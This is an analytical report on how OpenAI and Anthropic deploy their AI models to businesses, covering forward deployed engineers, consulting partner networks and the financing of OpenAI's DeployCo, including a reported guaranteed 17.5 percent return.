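Many cases are less obvious, and OpenAI has a platform team within the FDE group to help with them. The engineers described in OpenAI's *Platform Engineer, Forward Deployed Engineering (FDE)* travel little. They join a customer team for a while, look for problems that recur across customers, and agree early with the product teams on what to generalise, what to leave alone and what counts as ready to hand over. This helps because the engineer on site has a strong incentive to finish the customer's system and move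 on, and little time to clean up the code for others to use.

### How Klarna's policies became a product

The best-documented case of customer work turning into a product began at Klarna in 2023. Klarna wanted a model to handle customer service, which meant following more than 400 policies. Writing instructions for each one by hand would have taken too long. Jarvis worked with Klarna on a template that engineers could fill in with each policy and the tools it needed, along with a set of evals for each type of request. Using the template and evals, they went from about 20 policies to more than 400.

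OpenAI turned the method into an internal framework called Swarm. It later released Swarm as open-source code, partly because few people inside the company were interested in it, and Swarm became popular with outside developers on GitHub. Meanwhile the team tried the method at the phone company T-Mobile, on a customer service project it considered ten times more complex. The method still worked, with some additions. OpenAI's product team then built the Agents SDK, a toolkit for making agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a task in several steps using other software. AgentKit followed in 2025 and added a visual editor.

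This is Jarvis's account of his own team's success, but the steps he describes are specific and Swarm's code is public. His account also suggests that product teams don't automatically adopt what engineers learn from customers. The engineers had a working method in 2023, but the product organisation adopted it only after outside developers and a second large customer had shown that it was useful. If OpenAI had stayed focused on consumers, Swarm might have remained a free framework with no team behind it.

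### How T-Mobile's calls reached the model

The T-Mobile project also led to changes in a model. T-Mobile wanted a model that could talk, because many of its customers prefer to phone. Phone calls are hard to get right because a short delay or a clumsy interruption makes the conversation feel wrong, and they are hard to test because someone has to judge whether a five-minute call went well. T-Mobile had tested OpenAI's models for six months before it got access to gpt-realtime, OpenAI's new voice model, according to CX Today's *OpenAI’s Latest Moves Put Many Voice AI Startups on Notice*.

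Sherwin Wu and Olivier Godement, who led engineering and product for OpenAI's developer platform, discussed the project in *Inside OpenAI Enterprise*, a September 2025 episode of the BG2 podcast. They said that many of the improvements in the new voice model came from what OpenAI had learned at T-Mobile, where its engineers had seen what a good call was like for that customer. They didn't explain whether OpenAI trained models on call recordings or only used the project to change how it judged them. The second seems more likely from the way they put it, and it would raise fewer problems over customers' data.

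The same podcast covered a project from which OpenAI could learn much less. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab, wanted to use OpenAI's o3 model for research but, for security reasons, couldn't send its questions to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's engineers instead carried the model's weights to New Mexico and installed them on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to outside networks. OpenAI can't see most of what the scientists do with the model and knows only what they choose to tell it.

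### Why the customer can't just write it down

This travel would be unnecessary if the chipmaker could send OpenAI a document on how to debug its chips. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, gave the classic explanation of why sending a document often fails in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994). He defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form a particular person can use. When the information needed to solve a problem is sticky, people tend to solve the problem where the information already is.

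Information can be sticky because the people who have it don't know they have it. Von Hippel borrows the philosopher Michael Polanyi's example of swimmers, who stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, though few could tell you so. Doctors, too, often can't list the rules they use to reach a diagnosis. The same is probably true of experts who debug chips, which would explain why OpenAI's engineers recorded what the experts did instead of relying on their descriptions.

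There may also be too much information to send, with no way of knowing which part matters. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who said that a copy of a gravitational wave detector might fail because nobody thought to mention that the technician weighs down the glued parts with a physics journal.

His most relevant evidence comes from a study with Marcie Tyre of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked two or three hours' drive from the factories. Work on each problem moved between factory and lab about twice on average, and as many as seven times. Each fact was easy to send to the lab, but the engineers couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had gone to the factory and tried things. They then took the results back to the lab, which had the specialist equipment, and sometimes had to return to the factory.

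An FDE's work is very similar. Knowledge of the chipmaker's bugs and knowledge of how to train a model are in different places. Von Hippel argues that going back and forth makes sense if the results people carry between the two places are easier to move than the knowledge they used to produce them. A painter can't explain a whole creative process to a paint manufacturer, but can ask for an exact shade of green. The manufacturer can supply the paint without teaching the painter any chemistry.

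With a good eval, a lab's researchers can run the chipmaker's tests on a new model and see how many it passes, without knowing how chip engineers think. This is the main reason to write evals before building much else. But evals contain only what the engineer on site thought to include, so a habit that nobody mentioned will be missing from them.

People who solve many problems of the same type get better at them, which is an argument for keeping the work with specialists at the lab. *Economics of Product Development by Users* (von Hippel, 1998) accepts this but argues that the cost of moving local information often outweighs the benefit. Forward deployed engineering offers some of both advantages by sending the specialist to the information, but it requires a highly paid engineer to work for one customer at a time.

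Labs can also train the customer's engineers, which passes on some of the specialist's knowledge without placing the specialist there. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would spend $100 million to train 10,000 engineers from other companies by the end of 2027 (*Claude Frontier Academy*). The course starts with four days in person, followed by 12 weeks of practice at the engineer's own company (IT之家, *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质*, 2026). The choice of a course over a published manual suggests that the skill is hard to write down. The academy should also generate substantial sales of Claude.

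### When a product company becomes a contractor

The main risk of placing engineers inside customers' companies is that a company that meant to sell one product to many customers ends up building a different system for each. Suppose each new customer needs three engineers for a year. Ten customers need 30 engineers and 50 need 150, plus others to maintain the systems built in previous years. Payroll grows along with revenue because the fiftieth customer takes as much work as the tenth. If engineers can reuse half of the work, each customer takes perhaps half the time, and improvements to the shared part reach every customer.

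Andrusko calls this the services trap, and his questions for startups are a reasonable way to spot it. He asks whether a customer still needs as many engineers in its third year, and what would break if the company signed 50 customers next year. A company in the trap reuses little code and has to hire about as fast as its revenue grows. Another sign, from Bai, is an engineer having to learn 55 separate code repositories to keep old customers' systems running. He considers custom development a legitimate business, but Palantir was trying to build a different one.

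Palantir built its customers' systems from shared parts. Its engineers started with common tools for modelling data, controlling access, running workflows and displaying results, and wrote new code mostly where a customer's needs differed. Foundry, its main commercial product, consists of hundreds of such components. The first contract was often small, and Palantir was willing to pay for its own engineers' time to win an important customer. As the customer found more uses for the software, more of the revenue came from subscriptions and less from services. Software engineers were no longer outnumbered after 2016, as one would expect if more of each customer's system came from the shared product.

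Palantir needed many years and very patient investors to do this. It also had customers, such as intelligence agencies, whose problems were serious enough to justify months of an engineer's time. Andrusko doubts that most startups can copy it. He suggests they limit each deployment to about 90 days, cap the number of engineers per million dollars of revenue, and turn custom code into reusable templates every quarter.

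OpenAI has similar rules. Jarvis expects about 20 percent of the work for a first customer to be reusable, rising to 50 percent after two or three more customers. His team then passes the solution to the part of OpenAI that sells to many customers. His engineers hand over what they build to the customer's staff or a partner to run. He says the team turns down well-paid work that would teach it nothing, because he has seen consulting firms try to become product companies and fail when the fees were too good to give up.

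Still, he thinks his team's biggest mistake was generalising too early. It took ChatGPT features that seemed useful to businesses and looked for problems they might solve, which mostly didn't work. Projects that began with one customer's specific problem nearly always produced something reusable. A low share of reusable code is therefore acceptable with the first customer but would be worrying with the fifth.

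It is too early to say whether OpenAI has managed to turn its work for individual customers into reusable products. The Agents SDK is a success, but Jarvis said in 2025 that most of the team's product ideas were still at an early stage. The team grew from two engineers to 140 in under two years, which could mean that the method works or that every customer needs its own engineers. OpenAI doesn't publish the revenue or reuse figures that would show which is true.

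OpenAI could afford to turn down fees because it had investors' money and revenue from its models. A separate company that depends on fees will find this harder. Andrusko also warns that engineers in a separate services unit stop influencing the product, and their work gradually becomes more like ordinary contracting.

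## Early 2026: consulting firms as the route to large customers

OpenAI had only a few dozen forward deployed engineers (FDEs) at the end of 2025. The biggest consulting firms have hundreds of thousands of staff, many of whom already work inside the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic want as customers. In early 2026 both labs tried to reach more customers by training consultants at these firms, which was much quicker than hiring that many engineers.

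### OpenAI's Frontier Alliances

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini. The four firms help customers adopt Frontier, which OpenAI had launched earlier that month as a platform for building and supervising AI agents. OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026) argues that businesses' results from AI now depend less on the models' intelligence than on how businesses build and run agents.

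Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini to push its Frontier* that McKinsey and BCG mainly advise executives on where to use agents and how to reorganise jobs around them, while Accenture and Capgemini also connect Frontier to the customer's data and software. OpenAI's own forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) work alongside all four firms.

Each firm pays for a dedicated group of consultants, who have to earn OpenAI's certification. In return, OpenAI offers technical help, advance information about its products and access to its product and research teams. OpenAI didn't announce a sum or specify who would sign the customer's contract.

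Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's revenue chief, told CNBC that the company had turned to consultancies because they already had close relationships with large businesses. TechInformed reported that she also said demand was more than any single company could handle. OpenAI was in a hurry to win these customers. Its finance chief had said in January that businesses brought in about 40 percent of revenue and that she expected the share to approach 50 percent by the end of the year.

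### The Claude Partner Network

Anthropic launched its own programme, the Claude Partner Network, on 12 March 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* (2026) describes it as formalising relationships Anthropic already had with consulting firms. Deloitte and Accenture, for example, had signed large agreements in late 2025.

Anthropic committed $100 million to the Claude Partner Network to pay for training, technical support and shared marketing, according to its *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026). CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push* reports that a significant part goes directly to partners. Anthropic also planned to make its partner team five times larger and to have Applied AI engineers help partners with live deals, though the partners' consultants still do most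 of the work.

By early June more than 40,000 firms had applied to join, and more than 10,000 consultants had earned a certification. A consultant's certification counts towards the firm's rank only if that consultant has used Claude in the past 90 days. For the lowest of three tiers, a firm needs 10 such consultants, two customers using Claude in production and one public customer story. The top tier requires 100 customers across at least three regions, 15 public stories and 1,000 certified consultants, so the total certified by early June would have been enough for about ten top-tier firms.

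The partners are also large customers. Deloitte is making Claude available to 470,000 people, Cognizant has rolled it out to roughly 350,000, and KPMG is introducing it across a workforce of more than 276,000. These three firms account for about 1.1 million people, roughly a hundred times the number of certified consultants at all partners combined. The headcounts in partnership announcements are therefore a poor guide to how many people can install Claude for other companies.

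### OpenAI's $150 million partner fund

On 14 June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a broader programme, the OpenAI Partner Network, with $150 million of funding and a target of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. Colleen Kapase, who runs it, told CRN that the money would go towards training, project delivery, partners' costs and marketing (*OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*).

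Even if OpenAI spent all of it on training, that would come to $500 per consultant. Anthropic's Claude Frontier Academy, which trains other companies' engineers, has a budget of $10,000 per engineer. Most of OpenAI's certified consultants will presumably know its products reasonably well but won't be able to do an FDE's job.

For harder projects, OpenAI is testing Forward Deployed Experts, a programme in which its engineers train partners' staff at its headquarters. Only top-tier firms can take part, according to CRN's *OpenAI’s New Partner Network*, although the wider network is open to specialist firms of 100 to 150 people.

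OpenAI ranks partners partly on their sales performance and how often they sell jointly with its staff, while Anthropic ranks them on trained people, working deployments and customer endorsements. Anthropic's partners can't rise a tier just by selling more Claude, though Anthropic pays them separately for new business.

### Who signs the contract

A customer who hires one of Anthropic's partners will usually have two contracts. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement* does not itself give a firm the right to resell Claude, so the customer buys Claude from Anthropic, or from a company with separate permission to sell it, and hires the partner to do the work. The partner may also earn a fee for introducing a new customer. Anthropic's *Referral Partner Program Terms and Conditions*, which predate the network, promise this fee when the customer signs for Anthropic's services.

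The partner takes on most of the project's legal risk. Suppose a consultant builds the physician network's authorisation system, the system sends an insurer the wrong patient's notes, and the patient sues Anthropic. The partner would have to defend Anthropic and pay any damages, except to the extent that Anthropic directly caused the mistake.

It is unclear from OpenAI's announcements whether OpenAI or the consulting firm signs the contract with the customer. But OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* include rules for subcontractors who work on its behalf, so in at least some projects OpenAI probably holds the contract and pays another firm to help.

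### How large is the gap between buying AI and using it?

Both labs justify these networks by arguing that businesses buy AI and then struggle to use it. The most quoted evidence comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which said that 95 percent of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The researchers worked with Project NANDA, an MIT group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025, they reviewed more than 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

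The paper's own figures don't support its headline. It reports that 60 percent of organisations had looked into task-specific AI tools, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into successful use. Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that 80 percent of the organisations had never run such a pilot. Of those that had, a quarter succeeded. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, as he thinks likely, the successful 5 percent are two or three organisations.

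The definition of success was also demanding. Users or executives had to describe a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a project that broke even would have counted as a failure. But an appendix defines success less strictly, as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025) reports an objection from Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, that the 95 percent figure appears in one sentence with no account of how the researchers reached it.

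Wiblin adds that all four authors work on AI agents, which the report recommends as the solution. The interviews may still be useful, but the 95 percent figure is best ignored.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better survey, which put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in the first three countries, and a university ran the Australian one. The American and British surveys recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and pay them nothing, because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

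They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, while 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average over the next three.

These are executives' estimates, and "using AI" can mean very limited use. The most common use was generating text, and the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Many of the 89 percent may never have tried the kind of project that would change their sales. The survey also ended before most 2026 models came out, so the figure is probably out of date.

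Individual workers report more benefit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. McKinsey sells advice on closing this gap, and people aren't very good judges of their own productivity. Still, the two surveys are compatible, because a nurse who drafts letters faster won't raise a clinic's income unless the clinic also changes how many patients it sees or how it handles claims.

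It is harder to show that outside help closes this gap. Challapally and colleagues report that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, against 33 percent for tools that companies built themselves. But a table in the same report labels almost identical figures as percentages of deployments, and they add up to 99 percent, so the reported rates may be each group's share of the successes rather than its success rate. Challapally and colleagues also concede that companies that choose outside partners may differ in other ways, and the partners were mostly suppliers of AI tools. The figures are therefore weak evidence for hiring a consultancy.

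### What consultants do well

The interviews are more useful on trust. One head of procurement at a consumer goods company said the company would rather wait for its existing outsourcing firm to add AI than switch to an unknown supplier, because that firm already understood its policies and processes. Existing suppliers and their referrals were also among the most common ways leaders found AI products. AI labs are well known, but their engineers are new to the customer, whereas a consultancy may have worked with the same finance department for ten years.

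Consultants also know their clients' industries. Kahn reports that the Frontier Alliances give OpenAI sector expertise it lacks in-house. A consulting firm's engineer who has installed claims software at five insurers will know which rules vary between them, whereas a lab's engineer would have to ask.

The clearest advantage of using consulting firms is their scale. An executive at EPAM, a software services company in Anthropic's network, told CRN that the company has more than 650 large AI programmes among its roughly 1,500 clients. OpenAI's in-house team was far too small to staff that many.

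### Where they fall short for a lab

An FDE who finds that a model keeps misreading a document can tell a researcher at the same company. A consultant has to report it to a manager at the consultancy, perhaps get the client's permission to describe the problem, and then find the right person at the lab. OpenAI promises its alliance partners access to its researchers, which should help, but a consultant's main job is to finish the project, and a workaround is usually quicker than a report. The labs don't publish figures on how much partners tell them, so the amount of feedback they lose this way is hard to know.

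The lab also has to pass information to the partner. Kapase said that OpenAI now releases major models about every six weeks, so a consultant can no longer qualify in January and rely on that knowledge for the rest of the year. OpenAI will therefore have to train 300,000 people repeatedly, and training them even once is difficult.

Consultancies also work with several labs. All four members of the Frontier Alliances had earlier deals with OpenAI's rivals, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*. Accenture joined both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes within three months, which Anthropic's agreement explicitly allows. The four firms also earn money from installing software by Salesforce, Microsoft and ServiceNow, whose products Frontier might replace. Working with several labs is mostly good for customers, who can get advice from a firm able to install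 more than one model, but less good for a lab that has paid to train that firm.

Funding from the labs might also bias that advice. Anthropic requires partners to tell government customers in writing before using its funding or other benefits on those customers' projects. The network agreement has no similar rule for private customers.

Many consultancies charge for their staff's time. Ten consultants at $2,000 a day earn the firm $2 million over 100 days. If Claude halves the time, the firm earns $1 million, unless it raises its rates or quickly finds another project. The consultancy therefore has reason to take the full 100 days, while the lab would like the customer to finish early and start using Claude for something else.

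Consultancies would also lose existing business if some of these projects succeeded. Challapally and colleagues found that some of the largest savings, between $2 million and $10 million a year, came from ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing. Several of the labs' biggest partners sell that kind of outsourcing.

Anthropic seems to have noticed the problem with rewarding effort. CRN's *Anthropic Targets Enterprise AI Growth With Services Partner Track, Outcome-Based Incentives* quotes Karl Kadon, who runs Anthropic's partner programme, as saying he didn't want to "reward inputs". Anthropic was designing a payment for deployments that clearly improved customers' results, and planned to introduce it later in 2026. That would give partners a reason to finish deployments well, though it wouldn't change what their clients pay them for.

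### Why the labs wanted a channel of their own

Within three months of these launches, both labs had announced deployment companies, but neither presented its company as a replacement for the consultants. Kapase said in June, a month after OpenAI launched DeployCo, that deployment was "probably the biggest need we have" from partners. McKinsey and Capgemini, both members of the Frontier Alliances, invested in DeployCo.

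When Anthropic announced its new services company in May, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". He called the partnerships with systems integrators central to reaching large enterprises, and said that the new company, meant for mid-sized customers, would add operating capacity and capital from investors.

Mid-sized companies may be good customers for this. In the MIT interviews, the best of them went from pilot to full use in about 90 days, while large enterprises took nine months or more. A firm that charges by the project can also serve several of them in the time a consultancy spends on one bank. But high demand doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted to own part of the new company, because its partner network was already open to firms with as few as ten certified people, and any of them could have served a community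 bank.

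## May 2026: OpenAI sets up a majority-owned deployment company

On 11 May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, with 19 outside partners and more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it, unlike the consulting firms in OpenAI's partner programmes.

OpenAI had been working on the idea since at least early April, when overseeing the planned venture with private equity firms became one of Brad Lightcap's main tasks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). A private equity firm buys companies, tries to raise their value and sells them. While it owns them, it can press their managers to try a new technology, and many of these companies are too small to have their own AI engineers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* describes the portfolio companies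 as a built-in distribution channel for the labs.

### The owners

TPG, an American private equity firm, leads the investors, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. OpenAI also lists two banks, Goldman Sachs and BBVA, along with Warburg Pincus, SoftBank Corp., WCAS, Goanna, Emergence Capital and B Capital. The consultancies McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company (separate from Bain Capital) invested too. The copy of OpenAI's announcement on Advent's website adds Thrive, which brings the total to 16 of the 19 firms.

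Several of these investors have other ties to the labs. BBVA, a Spanish bank, was already a customer of OpenAI's in-house FDEs. TPG owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Goldman Sachs is the only firm to have backed both labs' deployment companies.

The consultancies are the most surprising investors, since DeployCo may take work from them. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) offers a generous reading, in which they learn about OpenAI's plans and pass this on to clients, and a cynical one, in which OpenAI has persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement. Capgemini (2026) says the investment brings closer access to OpenAI's research and product development, which fits the generous reading. The two readings could both be right, since a consultancy that expects to lose business to DeployCo might still prefer to own part of it.

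News reports give DeployCo's value as either $10 billion or $14 billion. Axios calls the $10 billion figure the pre-money valuation, which is the agreed value of the company before the new investment. Adding the $4 billion investment gives $14 billion. If the investors had bought ordinary shares at that valuation, they would own about 29 percent of the company (4/14).

Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reported that OpenAI would put $500 million into DeployCo at first and could add $1 billion later. On those figures, OpenAI supplied about one-ninth of the starting money and kept well over half of the company. The investors were presumably paying for OpenAI's name, its engineers and its knowledge of its own models, because DeployCo had little else to offer yet.

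Quartz also reported that OpenAI would hold super-voting shares, which carry more than one vote each. OpenAI doesn't need them to win an ordinary vote while it owns most of the shares, but they could help it keep control if DeployCo later sold many more shares. For example, if OpenAI's shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one, OpenAI could fall to 20 percent of the shares and still cast 71 percent of the votes. The trade publication Capacity mentions board seats for the private equity investors, though presumably too few to outvote OpenAI.

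OpenAI has confirmed that it owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it, as well as the number of partners and the $4 billion. The valuation, OpenAI's own contribution, the super-voting shares and the investors' guaranteed return all come from press reports. These details may be hard to check for some time because DeployCo is a Delaware limited liability company, whose owners can agree to almost any terms and don't have to publish them.

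### A guaranteed 17.5 percent a year

The most unusual of these terms is a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5 percent, with a cap on the investors' profits. Quartz reports that the return is annual and the arrangement lasts five years. Axios notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither the guarantee nor the cap.

On $4 billion, 17.5 percent comes to $700 million a year. With simple interest, the investors would earn $3.5 billion over five years and also get back their original $4 billion:

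$4 billion × (1 + 5 × 0.175) = $7.5 billion

With compound interest, each year's unpaid return earns a return of its own in later years. The debt to investors would grow to $4.7 billion after one year, $5.5 billion after two, $6.5 billion after three, $7.6 billion after four and about $9.0 billion after five:

$4 billion × 1.175⁵ ≈ $8.96 billion

The published reports don't specify which method applies, but compounding is more likely if DeployCo pays nothing until the end. Turning $4 billion into $7.5 billion over five years is an annual return of only 13.4 percent as investors normally measure it. The simple total would be right if DeployCo paid out $700 million in cash every year, but a new company that plans to spend its money on engineers and acquisitions probably won't do that.

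The final bill also depends on when the investors pay in. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) describes them as contributing the $4 billion over the same five years. In TPG's *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026), the transcript of an August call with analysts, chief executive Jon Winkelried said that TPG, OpenAI and the other firms had "committed" more than $4 billion. Private equity firms often use that word for money they have promised but not yet paid. If the investors paid $800 million at the start of each year, the total would compound to about $6.7 billion by the end of the fifth year. Winkelried's figure could also include OpenAI's own $500 million, which would lower the sum slightly.

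### Who pays if DeployCo falls short

A guarantee is only as good as whoever stands behind it, and here the reports leave two possibilities.

The guarantee may only be a preferred return that DeployCo owes its investors, paid before OpenAI receives its own share. If DeployCo is worth too little at the end to cover that return, the investors would take everything and still get less than they were promised. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* suggests this reading, since it describes the guarantee as a minimum return on preferred equity, the class of shares that a company pays first.

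OpenAI may instead have promised to make up any shortfall from its own funds. The Next Web's later article takes this view, and Quartz also describes the return as a commitment by OpenAI. If they are right, the deal is close to a $4 billion loan to OpenAI at 17.5 percent. The Next Web expects accountants and regulators to take an interest in it eventually.

The table compares the investors' minimum payouts under both versions with what ordinary shares would have brought them. It assumes that the return compounds and that the investors paid in all $4 billion on the first day.

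| DeployCo's value after five years | Ordinary shares (29 percent) | Preferred return only | Preferred return plus OpenAI's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $1.4 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion, including $4 billion from OpenAI |
| $14 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| $31 billion | $8.9 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |

So DeployCo would have to more than double in value, from $14 billion to about $31 billion, before ordinary shares paid as well as the guaranteed minimum. Above that, the cap could limit the investors' return, although Axios doesn't give its level. Unless the cap is very high, a spectacular success seems likely to pay the investors less than a traditional deal would have, though The Next Web argues the opposite. If DeployCo were worth $60 billion, ordinary shares would have paid them about $17 billion, and OpenAI would keep any part of that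 above the cap.

TPG's remarks to analysts give some support to a preferred return. TPG made the investment partly through a strategy it calls Hybrid Solutions, and "hybrid" in finance usually means something between a loan and ordinary shares. TPG's president, Todd Sisitsky, said the firm was excited about the "structure of the investment" as well as the opportunity. These remarks fit a deal that protects investors, but they don't show who provides the protection. The preferred return is therefore fairly well supported, while it is plausible but unproven that OpenAI must cover a shortfall.

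### Why OpenAI might accept these terms

A return of 17.5 percent is expensive compared with ordinary borrowing, and OpenAI had no trouble raising money elsewhere. It must have wanted something else from these investors, most likely access to their portfolio companies. OpenAI says DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The Next Web reports that the private equity firms agreed to make their companies available as captive customers. OpenAI's announcement contains no such promise, and the managers of a portfolio company might well resist one.

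The guarantee probably also makes up for the investors' lack of control. OpenAI supplies DeployCo's models and has the final say over its decisions. It could, for example, move profit from DeployCo to itself by raising the price that DeployCo or its customers pay for those models. Investors can't outvote OpenAI, so they have good reason to ask for a minimum return. OpenAI keeps control and most of the gain if DeployCo does very well.

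OpenAI can also profit from DeployCo's work even when DeployCo doesn't. A customer whose new system runs on OpenAI's models has to keep paying for them after the engineers leave. If that income is large enough, a poor return on DeployCo's shares may not matter much to OpenAI.

The timing may have helped the investors too. OpenAI and Anthropic were courting private equity firms in the same months, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) puts OpenAI's possible value at more than $1 trillion, so even the full $9 billion is less than 1 percent of that. If DeployCo helped to convince stock market investors that large companies would keep buying from OpenAI, OpenAI's executives might consider the guarantee cheap.

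TPG's reasons are easier to see. TPG partner Peter McGoohan expects the AI services market to eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Wall Street Journal report that 赵 summarises. TPG also hopes that DeployCo will raise the value of companies it already owns and help it judge new ones. It would get those benefits even if DeployCo paid only the minimum.

### Who runs DeployCo

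OpenAI's launch announcement didn't name a chief executive. The best-known member of DeployCo's management is Arnaud Fournier, its chief technology officer since April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices* reports that he was OpenAI's first FDE and co-founded the team two years earlier. He later ran its work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and its work for particular industries worldwide.

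Lightcap was responsible for the venture within OpenAI until he announced his departure on 11 August. In an account of the departure, Forlini does not name anyone to take over DeployCo.

Denise Dresser, who had spoken for OpenAI in Capgemini's launch statement, announced her departure in the same week. OpenAI said her successor would lead its global revenue organisation, which may or may not include DeployCo. Greg Brockman, who took over the revenue organisation in early July according to Fortune (2026), is the most likely person to oversee DeployCo now, but its formal reporting line is unclear.

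Within three months of its launch, DeployCo had lost both the executive who set it up and the one who had presented it to customers. Fournier's presence gives its engineering some continuity, but a technology chief would not normally settle a dispute with OpenAI over who gets a customer or how many engineers to lend.

### Separate from OpenAI, and part of it

Keeping DeployCo separate from OpenAI has practical benefits. A research lab's rules on pay, hiring and travel may not suit a company that has to place hundreds of people in customers' offices, and a company that expects to run a consulting firm can buy one more easily. But if DeployCo is also meant to be an extension of OpenAI, people and information have to move between the two companies.

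The movement of people is the best-documented part. Fournier came from the in-house team, and 赵 reports that some of its other members are joining DeployCo temporarily to help it grow. They already know which researcher to call about a fault in a model, while a newcomer from an acquired firm has to find out. But lending them leaves OpenAI's small in-house group with fewer engineers for its own projects, which OpenAI chose because it might learn from them.

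OpenAI also promises that DeployCo's engineers will be able to build for upcoming models. Suppose a customer's invoices contain tables that the current model often misreads. An engineer who knows that the next model handles them well can have a person check the tables for a few weeks, rather than spend two months writing a workaround that the new model could make unnecessary by the time it's finished.

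The in-house team had early access to an image generator for its Coca-Cola project, but OpenAI hasn't said whether DeployCo's staff can use unreleased models or only hear about them. It is also unclear how much they may tell customers about these models.

OpenAI's third promise is what it calls a unified experience for customers, whether they work with OpenAI, DeployCo or both. This could mean at least one shared account manager and one set of security checks. According to 赵, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers in July and planned to favour companies with a long relationship with OpenAI. That should make the promise easier to keep, because OpenAI's people already know those customers. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say which company signs the contract or which one handles complaints if a project fails.

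The deployment company is also supposed to pass lessons from customers back to OpenAI. Fournier told The Decoder that OpenAI doesn't train its models on customers' data unless a customer explicitly asks, which very few do. He said such cases become research partnerships with a long legal review. Otherwise, engineers report weaknesses in the models and gaps in the tools, much as the in-house team does.

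Fournier's examples were Swarm, the framework that became OpenAI's Agents SDK, and a project at BBVA. Both began with the in-house team before DeployCo existed, so they are good evidence that OpenAI's own engineers can influence its models and products, but not yet that DeployCo's engineers can. An engineer who joined from an acquired firm and has never worked at OpenAI may find it harder to get a researcher's attention.

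### From the first visit to a working system

OpenAI has published an outline of how DeployCo works with a customer. One of DeployCo's first projects is at Conservice, a TPG portfolio company that manages clients' utility bills. TPG has described the project's aims but not the daily work, so the details below are illustrative.

In the first stage, which OpenAI calls a focused diagnostic, engineers at Conservice might follow a few hundred bills from arrival to payment and record where staff step in. They might find that most bills go through without trouble, while a small share take up most of the staff's working day. One bill might have the wrong meter number, and another might be four times higher than the month before.

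A good diagnostic can change what the customer asks for. BBVA first wanted OpenAI's engineers to automate the writing of credit documents, an annual task. The engineers suggested a system that would assess credit risk continuously, so the bank could see every week or even every day how exposed it was to a war or a trade disruption. This project was more ambitious and also better for OpenAI, since a system that runs daily uses the company's models far more than one that runs once a year.

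Next, DeployCo and the customer's managers choose a small number of workflows. Conservice's project covers taking in bills, resolving those that don't fit the normal pattern, and checking quality. Each workflow needs its own connections, permissions and tests, so a company that starts with ten may not finish any.

The engineers then build the system. For a bill with an unusual total, the system might need last year's bills for the same building, the supplier's current prices and any notes from the property manager. It would suggest an explanation and a correction, which an employee would approve or reject.

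Testing has to account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the system reviews 1,000 unusual bills. If it sends 200 harmless ones to a human, Conservice loses some staff time. If it approves 20 wrong ones, clients overpay and may not notice for months. The engineers can make the system more cautious, so that it approves fewer wrong bills but sends more harmless ones to staff. Conservice has to decide how cautious it should be.

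The last step is production, when staff rely on the system for their normal work. OpenAI's outline ends there, with no typical timetable and no details about who repairs the system if a utility changes its bill format a year later. OpenAI's in-house team tries to hand its systems over to the customer or a partner, and DeployCo may do the same.

The private equity owners also have a role in deployment. Winkelried told analysts that a successful project needs people who know how to change a business as well as engineers, and that TPG has long done this work in its companies. An owner can tell a reluctant finance department to change its routine, which an outside engineer can't. The Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran told the Wall Street Journal that AI labs lack the consultancies' access to boards and senior executives. OpenAI replied that it often discusses AI strategy with boards.

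### Buying engineers: Tomoro and Northslope

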